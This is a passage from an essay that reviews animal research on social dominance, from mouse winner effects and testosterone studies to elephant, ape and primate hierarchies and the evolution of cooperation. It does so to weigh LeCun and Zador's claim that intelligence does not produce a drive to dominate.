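Hu's group came closer to an answer in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2017). They found neurons in the upper part of the same region that fired when a mouse made an effort in the tube. They then used optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light. Inhibiting the region made mice lose. When the researchers activated it, low-ranking mice began to win within seconds, and won 90% of contests against mice that normally beat them, according to Zhejiang University's *The Secret of “Winner-Effect” revealed by ZJU Scientists* (2017).

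Some of the promoted mice kept their new rank after the stimulation ended. Neuroscience News' *A Neural Switch for Becoming Alpha Male* (2017) reports that most mice with fewer than five stimulated wins returned to their old rank. One of the researchers told MEL Magazine that mice with six such wins later won without stimulation. The advantage also carried over to a different contest, in which mice on an ice-cold floor competed for one warm corner. Zhou and colleagues traced the lasting change to connections from the thalamus, a relay centre deeper in the brain, to the prefrontal region, which gives the winner effect a physical basis, at least in mice.

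The experiment shows that these mice persisted in contests, not that they wanted rank. Hu described the effect as an increase in perseverance, drive and "grit" rather than aggressiveness as such. A mouse that gives up less easily will rise in rank whether or not it cares about rank. The tube test also offers little evidence about what the winner wanted. *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* (Choi, Jeong and Koo, 2024) describes pushing as part of a mouse's natural movement forward, so the mouse may only have wanted to get to the other end.

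Many other changes to the brain help mice win. *Eliminating the VGlut2-Dependent Glutamatergic Transmission of Parvalbumin-Expressing Neurons* describes mutant mice that were more dominant than normal mice, though they moved and vocalised less well and were less sensitive to pain. An animal that feels less pain might do well in a shoving match without having a stronger wish to dominate.

Newer experiments identify more specific pathways. Choi and colleagues report that activating prefrontal neurons that connect to one part of the hypothalamus made mice win more contests for food, while activating neurons that connect to another part made them bite intruders more often. Winning and attacking can therefore depend on partly different pathways. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* (2025) describes a pathway that runs through the thalamus to another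 area of the cortex. According to *Atypical social behaviors in mouse models for Rett syndrome*, this pathway regulates how well mice compete while a hierarchy is forming. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* (2026) describes another pathway, deep in the midbrain, that regulates hierarchies among males. All of these results concern performance in contests, and a mouse could perform well because it wants the food.

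High-ranking mice may differ from others in a way that has little to do with rivals. De Paula Cunha Almeida, Cum and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal and Subcortical c-Fos Mapping of Reward Responses*, compared brain activity in male mice that received rewards in competition, in company or alone. The differences between high-ranking and low-ranking mice were greatest when the animals were alone, although the researchers had expected rank to matter most in competition. If dominant mice respond differently to rewards, they might compete harder for food without wanting to outrank anyone. The study measured brain activity without altering it, so the difference could also be a result of having held high rank.

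### Keeping track of rank

An animal that wants rank presumably has to know something about who ranks where, and some animals know a lot. Massen, Pašukonis and colleagues (2014), in *Ravens notice dominance reversals among conspecifics within and outside their social group*, played ravens recordings of encounters between other ravens. Some recordings fitted the existing hierarchy, and in others a low-ranking bird seemed to dominate a higher-ranking one. The ravens reacted differently to the two kinds, even when the recorded birds belonged to a neighbouring group. PBS's *ravens can recognize social order outside of their own communities* reports that the listening ravens showed more stress at reversals in their own group, especially among birds of their own sex, with whom they compete for rank.

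The reactions to rank reversals among neighbours are the best evidence that ravens keep track of rank, because the listener had no place in that hierarchy to gain or lose. The stronger reactions to reversals in their own group suggest that the birds also cared about these changes. But a change at the top could affect who gets food or who will attack whom, so a raven could worry about it without wanting to be at the top.

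Pinyon jays, American relatives of the crow, can judge their status relative to a stranger without fighting it. In *Pinyon jays use transitive inference to predict social dominance* (2004), by Paz-y-Miño C, Bond and Kamil, jays did this by watching how the stranger fared against birds they already knew. This ability is as useful to a cautious bird that wants to know when to retreat as it is to an ambitious one.

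Mouse brains also represent rank. Choi and colleagues describe groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex and a neighbouring area whose activity reflects an animal's relative rank and predicts the outcome of a contest for food. In *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, the activity of a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to a reward area varied with a mouse's established status. The reward area responds to many things that animals value, and a familiar subordinate may simply signal an easy meal, so this finding doesn't establish that mice enjoy having high rank.

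In 2005 Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt found that thirsty male rhesus macaques accepted less fruit juice in exchange for a look at the faces of high-ranking males, but wanted extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. Watching powerful animals is sensible if they are dangerous, so this preference doesn't show that the monkeys wanted to become powerful themselves.

### Is it testosterone?

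In their Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They point out that male elephants often fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants have no clear hierarchies. Among orangutans, males sometimes fight over females, and females do not seek dominance. These comparisons are good evidence that intelligence is not the cause, since males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent. They are weaker evidence that testosterone is the cause, because the sexes also differ in size and in what they can gain from a fight. A male that wins can father many more offspring than a female can bear.

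Many females compete for rank. The original pecking order was among hens, and the hierarchies of female primates are about as steep as those of males. The paper wasps and bumblebees that fight for rank are also female, and insects don't have testosterone as a sex hormone. Female spotted hyenas outrank the males that join their clan, even though those males have more testosterone.

Female capuchin monkeys can gain rank without any change in their hormones. *Female emancipation in a male dominant, sexually dimorphic primate under natural conditions* (Izar, Fernández-Bolaños and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 9,300 hours of observations of six wild groups in Brazil. In one of the species studied, females weigh 2.1 kg on average and males 3.5 kg. In both periods when a group had only one adult male, no female dominated him. But in the four periods when males made up at least half of the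 adults, the average female dominated 50% to 73% of them.

DomWorld had predicted this pattern. Where there are more males, they fight each other more, and those that lose often enough start losing to females as well. The capuchin data fit this explanation, since females dominated more males in groups where a larger share of male aggression was directed at other males. The evidence is observational, so something else about these groups might be responsible, and one period included only ten aggressive interactions. Izar and colleagues left out fights in which monkeys had allies, because the model doesn't include deliberate support.

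Among animals of the same sex, testosterone can be an effect of competition as well as a cause. In 1990 John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis to explain why testosterone in male birds rises and falls over the year. The hormone tends to be high when males compete for territories or mates and low when they care for young. If contests raise testosterone, a correlation between the hormone and dominance does not show that the hormone makes animals seek rank.

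Giving animals testosterone is a better test. Alan Dixson and Joe Herbert reported in 1977 that the hormone did not overturn the ranks of male talapoin monkeys, and that the aggression it produced was mostly against lower-ranking males. In *Testosterone's Bum Rap*, Sapolsky (2017) argues that differences in testosterone generally cannot explain why some individuals are more aggressive than others. He does think that it increases confidence and reduces fear, and that this explains the winner effect in laboratory animals. Testosterone cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the mice in the optogenetic experiment became winners without a change in their hormone levels, according to the researcher who spoke to MEL Magazine. In *Testosterone is grossly misunderstood*, published in *The Straits Times*, Sapolsky (2026) again rejects the idea that the hormone guarantees dominance.

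The human evidence mostly concerns aggression, which is a poor stand-in for wanting rank. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Shawn Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone levels and their aggression, so either one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Short-term changes in testosterone correlated somewhat more strongly with aggression, at about 0.11. In trials that gave people testosterone, the average effect was again about 0.05 and could have been due to chance.

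People can also seek status without aggression. In 2010 Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues gave about 120 women either testosterone or a placebo before a bargaining game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The women given testosterone made fairer offers. The researchers suggested that a rejection would lower the proposer's status, so a woman concerned about status would try to avoid one. If they are right, testosterone may increase a concern for status that meta-analyses of aggression would miss. But the women may simply have wanted to avoid losing the money, and one trial is not enough to establish which explanation is correct.

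LeCun and Zador's comparison could still be correct, since dominance could be weakly linked to testosterone and even more weakly linked to intelligence. But dominance hierarchies can form without testosterone, and testosterone doesn't reliably predict who will seek rank, so a mind that lacks it could still have a motive to dominate.

### When to call it an instinct

People often call the wish to dominate an instinct, which suggests that it develops without teaching. Some evidence for this comes from mice. *Single cell transcriptomic representation of social dominance in prefrontal cortex* notes that even isolated mice with no social experience show dominance, which they cannot have learned from watching others or from past wins. The behaviour may still be a by-product of something more general, such as boldness, that also develops without social experience.

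An instinct for rank should also have a mechanism of its own, as hunger does. When scientists activate certain neurons in a mouse that has just eaten, it starts eating again. Activating an equivalent mechanism for rank would make a mouse try to rise in the hierarchy without making it generally more persistent or more eager for food. The prefrontal neurons in Hu's experiments don't clearly meet this standard, because perseverance is useful for many things besides dominating others.

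The most convincing evidence that animals want rank would be an animal that pursues it when it brings nothing else. Some animals do seek out fights without any other reward. Siamese fighting fish will learn to swim through a ring to see their own reflection, which they threaten like a rival. In 2016 Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues trained male mice to poke their noses into a port for access to a weaker male, which they then attacked. Some of the mice kept coming back, though they received no food or mate. For these animals, attacking another male seems to be a reward in itself.

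This comes close to a dominance motive, but a mouse that wanted rank would have little reason to choose such an opponent, since beating a male that is already weaker does not raise the winner's rank. It should prefer to challenge the animal just above it, even when it is well fed and there are no females or territory to win. An experiment could test this. If mice consistently challenged the animal above them under those conditions, the human-only thesis would be hard to defend. Defenders of that thesis should also apply the same standard to people. High rank usually brings people money, comfort and admirers, so it is just as hard to tell whether they want rank for its own sake.

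## Are more intelligent species more given to dominance?

If intelligence produced a wish to dominate, more intelligent species should generally compete harder for rank than less intelligent ones. Two species of about equal intelligence should compete about equally hard, even in different habitats, and so should males and females of the same species, who are presumably about equally intelligent. Someone who believes that intelligence produces the wish could still say that no nonhuman animal is intelligent enough to have it, but it would be odd for intelligence to have no effect in chimpanzees and its full effect in humans.

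A steep hierarchy among clever animals is only weak evidence that they want rank. We learn more from clever animals that know each other, meet often and could dominate one another but rarely do. They probably don't want rank very much. There is also no agreed scale of intelligence for animals as different as elephants and octopuses. Primates are easier to compare, since great apes do better than monkeys and lemurs in most laboratory tests.

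### Orangutans

LeCun says orangutans have no drive to dominate. They suit his argument well because they are among the most intelligent animals and spend most of their time alone, but his claim is too strong for males.

Adult male orangutans come in two forms. A flanged male has broad cheek pads and a throat sac, weighs about twice as much as a female, and gives long calls that carry far. An unflanged male can father offspring but has no cheek pads and gives no long calls, and he may stay unflanged for many years. Flanged males don't tolerate each other and usually keep apart, but two that meet near a fertile female may fight, and many older males have scars or damaged fingers. One flanged male may dominate an area for years. Graham Banes, Biruté Galdikas and Linda Vigilant reported in 2015 that a male called Kusasi, at Camp Leakey in Borneo, had fathered most of the infants they tested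 from his years as the dominant male.

Unflanged male orangutans usually give way to flanged ones, but they still reproduce. At Ketambe in Sumatra, Sri Suci Utami and colleagues found in 2002 that unflanged males had fathered about half of the infants tested. Anne Maggioncalda, Robert Sapolsky and Nancy Czekala reported the same year that zoo males who were growing flanges had higher levels of stress hormones than those whose growth was on hold, which suggests that intimidation by big males is not what keeps the others small. Males do not choose this delay, but it means that many spend years of their adult lives largely outside the contest for rank.

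Female orangutans compete less, but they do sometimes dominate each other. Utami and colleagues observed dominance relationships among females at large fig trees in Ketambe, where several may feed at once. In Borneo, Cheryl Knott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the winner depended on where two females met, much as a canary dominates others near its own nest. In 2014 researchers at Tuanan, also in Borneo, saw a young female and an unflanged male attack an older female, who later died of her wounds. It was the first such killing recorded among orangutans.

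So orangutans do have dominance relationships, although fewer than apes that live in groups, probably because the fruit they eat is too thinly spread to feed many large apes together and they seldom meet. Their behaviour does not show whether they have a dominance motive, because a male who fights near a fertile female may want only the female. But LeCun denied that they have the motive because he thought it would be useless to them, and it would plainly be of some use to a flanged male.

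### Elephants

Asian elephants and African savannah elephants have large brains and long memories, and the females of both species live among relatives and eat a wide range of plants. De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016) compared dominance relationships in the two species in *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*, using observations from Uda Walawe in Sri Lanka, which gets about 1,500 mm of rain a year, and Samburu in Kenya, which gets 350 mm.

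In six years at Uda Walawe, Sri Lanka, the observers recorded only 75 interactions in which one female dominated or yielded to another, among 74 females. In less than three years at Samburu, Kenya, they recorded 264 among 66 females, although they used a narrower definition. The Samburu females had an orderly hierarchy, in which older females generally ranked above younger ones and some families ranked above others. At Uda Walawe, older females had only a slight advantage, the families had no clear order, and relationships between individuals were not significantly more transitive than expected by chance.

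De Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call ecological release. Food at Uda Walawe is more plentiful and predictable, and there are few predators to make large groups worthwhile, so females can avoid a conflict by splitting up. This fits the general conditions for hierarchies, but the evidence is thin, since a weak hierarchy could easily go undetected in 75 interactions among 74 animals. Elephant researcher Karpagam Chelliah also warned in a Mongabay article (2016) that elephants may settle their relative rank through chemical signals, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear. The two species separated about six million years ago, roughly when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees did, so their common ancestry alone doesn't guarantee that they are equally intelligent.

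Comparing populations of one species avoids this last problem. In *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, Gautam and Vidya (2023) studied female Asian elephants beside the Kabini reservoir in southern India. In the dry season the water recedes and exposes a grassland with about three times as much grass as the nearby forest, and elephants crowd into it. The average female there had about 1.2 contests an hour with members of her own clan, her wider social group. Contests between females of different clans were about twice as frequent. Of 92 encounters between groups from different clans, 84 were hostile. By contrast, a researcher who followed three clans in a neighbouring forest for three years saw only one hostile encounter between clans.

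The elephants in the forest were presumably no less intelligent than those on the grassland. Within Kabini clans, the rate of contests started by females was 0.58 an hour, close to the 0.61 that Gautam and Vidya give for female primates. Yet these frequent contests did not lead to a strong hierarchy within clans, and high-ranking females did not feed noticeably better than others. Gautam and Vidya conclude that de Silva's explanation may be wrong, because it attributes weak hierarchies to a shortage of contests. It is therefore still unclear why female Asian elephants have weak hierarchies, but crowding and good grass evidently affect how often they quarrel.

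Female African savannah elephants have clear ranks, but de Silva and colleagues note that high-ranking females do not seem to have more calves. The oldest females are also the largest, so younger ones might yield to them even if the older ones have no interest in being obeyed. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the females want rank for its own sake. High rank might also bring food or water without measurably increasing the number of calves.

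Rank among male elephants depends largely on size and on musth, a recurring state of heightened sexual activity and high testosterone. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* (LaDue, Vandercone and colleagues, 2022) reports that younger males almost always yield to older ones, but that musth can override age. A bull's rank can therefore change within weeks, while his intelligence presumably stays the same. Among African savannah elephants, older males may even suppress musth in younger ones, according to *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* (Madsen, Minge and colleagues, 2022).

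Even so, LaDue and colleagues found that aggression was rare among male elephants, both wild in Sri Lanka and captive in North America, and that friendly behaviour was more common. Differences in temperament between the sexes also seem modest. Seltmann, Helle and colleagues (2019), in *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females*, asked handlers in Myanmar to rate 257 working elephants. On a scale up to 8, males averaged 2.3 for aggressiveness and females 2.1, and ratings varied about as much among males as among females. These are handlers' impressions, but they suggest that many females are more aggressive than many males.

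### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are more closely matched. Their ancestors separated only about two million years ago, according to the University of Minnesota. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave both species a large set of cognitive tests in 2010, the overall results were similar, though chimpanzees did better with tools and bonobos on some social tasks.

The usual contrast between chimpanzee and bonobo societies exaggerates how peaceful male bonobos are. Adult male chimpanzees generally outrank all the females, and males spend years building alliances to rise in rank. Bonobos have a reputation for peace, and females often hold the highest positions. If the usual contrast were accurate, two equally clever apes would differ greatly in how much they cared about dominance, which would already be a problem for the universal thesis.

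*Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo with chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. Observers followed one male at a time from morning to night and recorded all his interactions. They spent 2,047 hours with male bonobos, according to National Geographic's *Peace-loving bonobos are more aggressive than we thought*. Male bonobos were more aggressive than male chimpanzees, with 2.8 times as many aggressive interactions and three times as many physical ones, according to Science Friday. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more often.

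Mouginot told The New York Times (2024) that aggression may be more common among bonobos because it is less risky. Male chimpanzees form more coalitions, so a male who attacks one rival may soon face several, whereas bonobo males mostly act alone. If she is right, chimpanzees fight less often because fights are more dangerous for them. This matches the Hawk-Dove game, in which more severe injuries lower the stable share of Hawks.

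*Bonobos are more aggressive than previously thought* (2024) reports that the researchers could not measure how badly the apes hurt each other. Severity matters because chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own and other communities. Brian Hare, an anthropologist who had argued that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive, accepted that parts of his theory needed refinement. But he told The New York Times, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." The species may therefore differ more in the severity of their aggression than in its frequency.

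Observations in zoos support part of this revision. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos* compares nine chimpanzee groups with thirteen bonobo groups and finds no difference in overall aggression or physical attacks. Female bonobos directed more aggression at males than males did at females, and chimpanzees showed the reverse. Aggression also varied considerably between groups of the same species, so comparing a few wild communities could give a misleading impression of either species.

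In 2025 Martin Surbeck and colleagues used nearly thirty years of observations from six wild communities to examine how female bonobos gain power over the somewhat larger males. Females won roughly three in five conflicts with males, and about 85% of the coalitions they formed were against males. Females also had more power over males in communities and periods with more frequent female coalitions. Since female bonobos usually leave the group they were born in, many of these allies were not close relatives.

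Female bonobos can dominate others, so their society is not an example of intelligence without dominance. Female chimpanzees have similar cognitive abilities but rarely dominate adult males. Numbers and alliances explain this difference better than intelligence does, although using an ally may take some intelligence.

### Which sex dominates in 121 primate species

Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison between the sexes in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*. They collected results from 253 studies of 121 species and recorded, where they could, how many contests between adult males and females each sex won. They called dominance strict if one sex won more than 90% of these contests or was reported to always win. They then looked for traits that went with dominance by one sex, allowing for similarities between closely related species.

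Contests between the sexes made up nearly half of all contests on average, but strict dominance by either sex was unusual. Of the 151 populations with data, females nearly always won in 20, males nearly always won in 25, and neither sex did in the other 106. Populations of the same species could differ widely. Female patas monkeys won none of their contests with males in one population and 61% in another, and female bonobos won between 48% and 79%, depending on the population.

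The traits associated with female dominance had to do with bodies, mating and living arrangements:

- Females won a median of 84% of contests in species whose males and females are the same size. Males had a strong advantage once they were more than 50% heavier.
- Strict female dominance occurred in 53% of monogamous species in the comparison and in no species in which one male typically mates with several females.
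- Females won 92% of contests on average in species that live in pairs and 82% in solitary species, but only 18% in species that live in groups.
- Females did better in species that live in trees, where they can more easily escape from males, than in species that live on the ground.

Huchard and colleagues think two explanations account for most of this. Females tend to dominate when they control whom they mate with, because males then have less to gain from force. They also tend to dominate when they compete strongly with other females, which may make them better prepared for contests with males. Female dominance was not associated with harsh or unpredictable climates, although biologists had often used Madagascar's climate to explain why female lemurs dominate males.

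Across species, there was less support for the winner and loser effects that seemed to explain female rank among Brazilian capuchins. Females won more often where males made up a larger share of the adults. But the explanation also requires females to win more as the share of contests between males rises, and they did not do so consistently. Female coalitions did not predict female dominance across species, although they appear important in bonobos. Coalitions may still help females in a few species without being the usual way they gain power.

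None of the predictors was a measure of intelligence, so the comparison does not test the universal thesis directly, but its results still fit the thesis poorly. Strict male dominance occurs mainly among great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, while strict female dominance occurs mainly among lemurs and their relatives, which usually do worse than apes in laboratory tests. Both groups therefore include societies in which one sex almost always wins. Anyone who attributes male apes' dominance to intelligence would also have to explain why intelligence does not make the females who yield to them domineering.

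These results have two limitations. Huchard and colleagues tested the traits one at a time, but many of them go together. For example, ground-living species often have large males that compete for several females. The study also measured which sex wins, not how much the animals care about winning. A species in which males and females each win half their contests could be either relaxed or extremely quarrelsome.

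### Ravens, dolphins and octopuses

Ravens show that clever animals can have a steep hierarchy even when they are free to come and go. In the Austrian Alps, between 20 and 80 of them gather to take food from zoo animals at feedings that last no more than 25 minutes. *Dominance in a socially dynamic setting* reports that the higher-ranking bird won more than 80% of conflicts when the difference in rank was large. Older birds and males generally ranked higher, but frequent visitors to the site ranked no higher than occasional ones.

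Female Asian elephants also live in groups whose membership keeps changing, but their hierarchies are weak or absent. Food could explain why they differ from ravens, without either species being more intelligent. A raven that leaves a carcass or a feeding trough may not find another that day, whereas an elephant at Uda Walawe can usually find more to eat elsewhere.

Dominance among bottlenose dolphins varies with sex and circumstance. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, males form pairs and trios that cooperate to keep females with them, and these small alliances join larger ones to take females from rivals or defend their own. In a 1997 study at a zoo near Chicago, Amy Samuels and Tara Gifford found that males consistently dominated females. The females had a stable ranking by age and seldom fought, while relations between the males were less stable. Dolphins in a pool cannot avoid each other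 as they can at sea, so these ranks may be clearer than those of wild dolphins.

Octopuses are the case most distant from humans. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, can solve puzzles to get food, and lives for a year or two, mostly alone. Yet in 1993 John Cigliano found that captive two-spot octopuses formed hierarchies, in which larger animals generally dominated smaller ones and had better access to dens. In 2016 David Scheel and colleagues reported that octopuses at a crowded site in Jervis Bay, Australia, often turned dark and stood tall before a confrontation, while paler animals tended to retreat. Octopuses can evidently dominate one another when they are crowded, but their intelligence does not make them seek out others to dominate.

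### Did competition for rank make animals intelligent?

Even if clever species were more competitive, intelligence might not be the cause. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, competition within groups helped to make primates intelligent. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed a version of it in 1976. He had watched wild gorillas, whose food was easy to find, and wondered why they needed the intelligence that apes show in laboratories. He suggested that their hardest problems came from dealing with other gorillas.

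The hypothesis proposes an evolutionary arms race. An animal that can remember its rivals, predict what they will do and recruit allies will have more offspring than one that can't. Its descendants spread, so the average rival becomes harder to outwit, and still greater intelligence becomes an advantage. Frans de Waal observed this kind of manoeuvring among chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the 1970s. An old male, Yeroen, lost his top position to Luit, then supported a younger male, Nikkie, against him. When Nikkie became the leader, Yeroen regained much of his access to females.

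Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Robin Dunbar found in the 1990s that primates in larger groups tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain involved in complex thought. In 2004 Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp found that observers had reported more deception in species with a larger neocortex, after allowing for how much researchers had studied each species. More direct evidence comes from a 2018 study by Benjamin Ashton and colleagues, in which wild Australian magpies from larger groups did better on four cognitive tests.

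In 2017, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham used data on more than 140 primate species to test whether social life or diet better explains brain size. Once they allowed for body size and common ancestry, diet predicted brain size, while group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than those of leaf-eaters. This might be because fruit-eaters have to remember where and when fruit ripens, or because fruit supplies more energy, which brains use a lot of.

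This is a serious difficulty for the social explanation, but it does not refute it. Group size is a crude measure of competition, since a group of five animals may compete more intensely than a group of twenty. Brain size is also a crude measure of intelligence, and Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton showed in 2017 that the results of such comparisons can change with the set of brain measurements used. Diet and social competition may both have contributed, to different degrees in different lineages. Social competition does not seem necessary for intelligence, since octopuses are intelligent and their ancestors probably did not live in groups with lasting relationships.

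If the Machiavellian hypothesis is correct, intelligence and dominance might occur together without one producing the other. Competition for rank would have favoured cleverness and might separately have favoured a wish for rank. This account is closer to the evolved-trait thesis than to the universal thesis.

Greater intelligence may also make high rank less valuable. In 1998 Bogusław Pawłowski, Catherine Lowen and Robin Dunbar found that high-ranking male primates had less of a mating advantage in species with a larger neocortex. They suggested that low-ranking males in these species use social skills, such as forming alliances or winning a female's cooperation, to mate despite their rank. Because these males have more alternatives to fighting their way up, selection for a strong dominance motive could weaken as intelligence grows.

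### Comparing intelligence and hierarchy directly

A direct test would measure cognitive abilities and the steepness of hierarchies in many species, and check whether the two rise together after allowing for ancestry, food, group size and body size. Neither the study of 121 primates nor the comparisons of elephants and apes does this. In a much smaller comparison in 2017, Marine Joly and colleagues gave cognitive tests to four macaque species whose hierarchies differ in strictness. All four did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the more tolerant species, whose hierarchies are less strict, did better at controlling their impulses and on a social task relevant to cooperation.

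The universal thesis predicts the opposite, although four related species are too few to establish a general trend. Comparing primates by diet gives another rough test. Gautam and Vidya cite an analysis in which fruit-eating and leaf-eating primates did not differ in how much they contested food. If fruit-eaters have larger brains, as DeCasien and colleagues found, then larger brains do not seem to lead to more contests over food. But the two analyses used different sets of species, and other differences between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters could hide an effect of intelligence.

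Without a direct comparison across many species, we can't rule out that intelligence has a modest effect on dominance, in either direction. Comparisons of two or three species could easily miss such an effect because the species also differ in food, size and mating. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that intelligence causes dominance, because competition might have produced the intelligence. A species could also have a steep hierarchy because its members differ greatly in strength.

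## How does cooperation evolve, and does it replace dominance?

Animals that live together also feed, groom and defend each other. If cooperation replaced dominance wherever minds became intelligent enough to see its benefits, intelligence would reduce dominance, which is the opposite of the universal thesis. But cooperation also has to evolve, and natural selection seems at first to favour animals that accept help and give none.

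*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes a game in which each of two animals can help the other. An animal that helps loses c offspring, and the other gains b. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gets nothing. If only one helps, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever the other animal does, an animal is better off by 1 if it refuses to help, or "defects". This is a form of prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players have reason to defect although both would do better if neither did. In the Hawk-Dove game a mixture of types was stable, but here defectors would take over completely unless something protects the helpers.

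### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how a gene for helping relatives can spread even if the helper has fewer offspring of its own. The relatives are likely to carry the same gene, so their extra offspring pass it on. The condition, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* gives it, is that rb − c must be greater than zero, where r is the relatedness between the two animals. With b = 3 and c = 1, it works out like this:

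| Recipient | r | rb | Is rb greater than c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sister, in ants, bees and wasps | 3/4 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Full sibling, in most other animals | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Half sibling | 1/4 | 0.75 | No |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No |

Selection would favour helping a cousin only if the cousin gained more than eight times what the helper lost. *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold* reports simulations in which populations near this threshold sometimes settled into a stable mixture of helpers and non-helpers, rather than changing abruptly from one type to the other.

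Sisters are so closely related in ants, bees and wasps because males develop from unfertilised eggs and pass on all their genes to every daughter. But a worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so if she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Biologists therefore no longer think the closeness of sisters explains why so many of these insects have workers that raise their sisters instead of breeding. Mating habits provide better evidence for kin selection. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues compared 267 species of bees, wasps and ants, and concluded that in all eight lineages they examined, females mated with only one male when worker castes first evolved. The early workers were therefore raising full siblings.

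Long-tailed tits allow a more direct estimate of costs and benefits. Birds whose own nests fail often help to feed the chicks at a relative's nest. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) found that helping made the birds less likely to survive, but benefited their relatives enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* objects that field studies of the rule were unlikely to find a violation, since they usually start from an existing behaviour, which selection presumably favoured. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* avoids this problem by letting simulated robots evolve under various costs, benefits and degrees of relatedness. The rule accurately predicted when the robots would evolve to share food.

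Researchers also dispute how much the rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form applies to all natural selection, even between unrelated animals, and it may explain little because it is so broad. The narrower claim, that costly help evolves more easily among close relatives, doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute.

### Returning favours

Unrelated animals can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* defines as cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

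Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another round with the same partner, as in the repeated-game payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*. A pair then plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players gain 2 each per round, or 2/(1 − w) in total. A constant defector that meets a tit-for-tat player gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A population of tit-for-tat players therefore resists defectors if 2/(1 − w) exceeds 3, which means w must be greater than 1/3. In general, w must be greater than c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. If w is 0.5, tit for tat earns 4 and the defector 3, but if w is 0.2, tit for tat earns 2.5 and the defector 3.

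Cooperation is harder to start. A lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the defectors around it, because it loses 1 in the first round with each partner and gains nothing later. But if w is 0.9, tit for tat earns 20 against another tit-for-tat player, and it does better than constant defection once more than one player in eighteen uses it. A family of cooperators could provide that initial share. Tit for tat also handles mistakes badly, because one accidental defection makes two such players take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them.

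Vampire bats are the standard example of reciprocity in animals. They live entirely on blood and can starve after two or three nights without it. Females often regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, note that these companions include unrelated bats as well as kin. *Reciprocity* describes experiments in which researchers removed a captive bat from its colony, fasted it for a day and recorded which bats fed it when it returned. In 2013 Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported that, in such experiments, the food a bat had received from another predicted what it gave in return about eight times better than relatedness did.

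The bats do give more to those that have fed them, but this doesn't show that they would stop feeding a partner that stopped giving. Two bats might feed each other only because they spend a lot of time together. Biologists have similar doubts about other species. *Game theory in biology* cites a review of animal societies, which concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity is rare and that other explanations are more important. One of these was coercion, so some of what looks like an exchange of favours may depend on dominance.

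### Choosing partners

An animal can also respond to a cheat by leaving. Suppose that each animal in a steady partnership gains 2 per round, and that a cheat gains 3 once before its partner leaves. If the cheat finds another trusting partner immediately, it gains 3 per round and does better than an honest partner. If the search takes one round, it gains 3 every two rounds, or 1.5 per round, and does worse. With these values, cheating is the worse strategy when the search takes more than half a round on average. This protection works even if the cheated partner never retaliates, but that partner needs somewhere else to go.

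The cleaner wrasse, a small fish of Indo-Pacific coral reefs, eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus* reports that one cleaner inspects about 2,300 clients a day and eats about 1,200 parasites. But cleaners prefer to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, as *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish* explains, and clients jolt when bitten. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* reports that after a bite, clients with access to several cleaners typically swim off, while those with only one cleaner nearby chase it.

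In 2005, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether cleaner fish cheat less when clients leave or chase them. They offered captive cleaners a plate of prawn and flakes, and the fish preferred the prawn. When the researchers responded to prawn-eating by withdrawing the plate or chasing the fish with it, the cleaners learned to eat more flakes. A fish can therefore learn to hold back when cheating ends a meal, without understanding why its client left.

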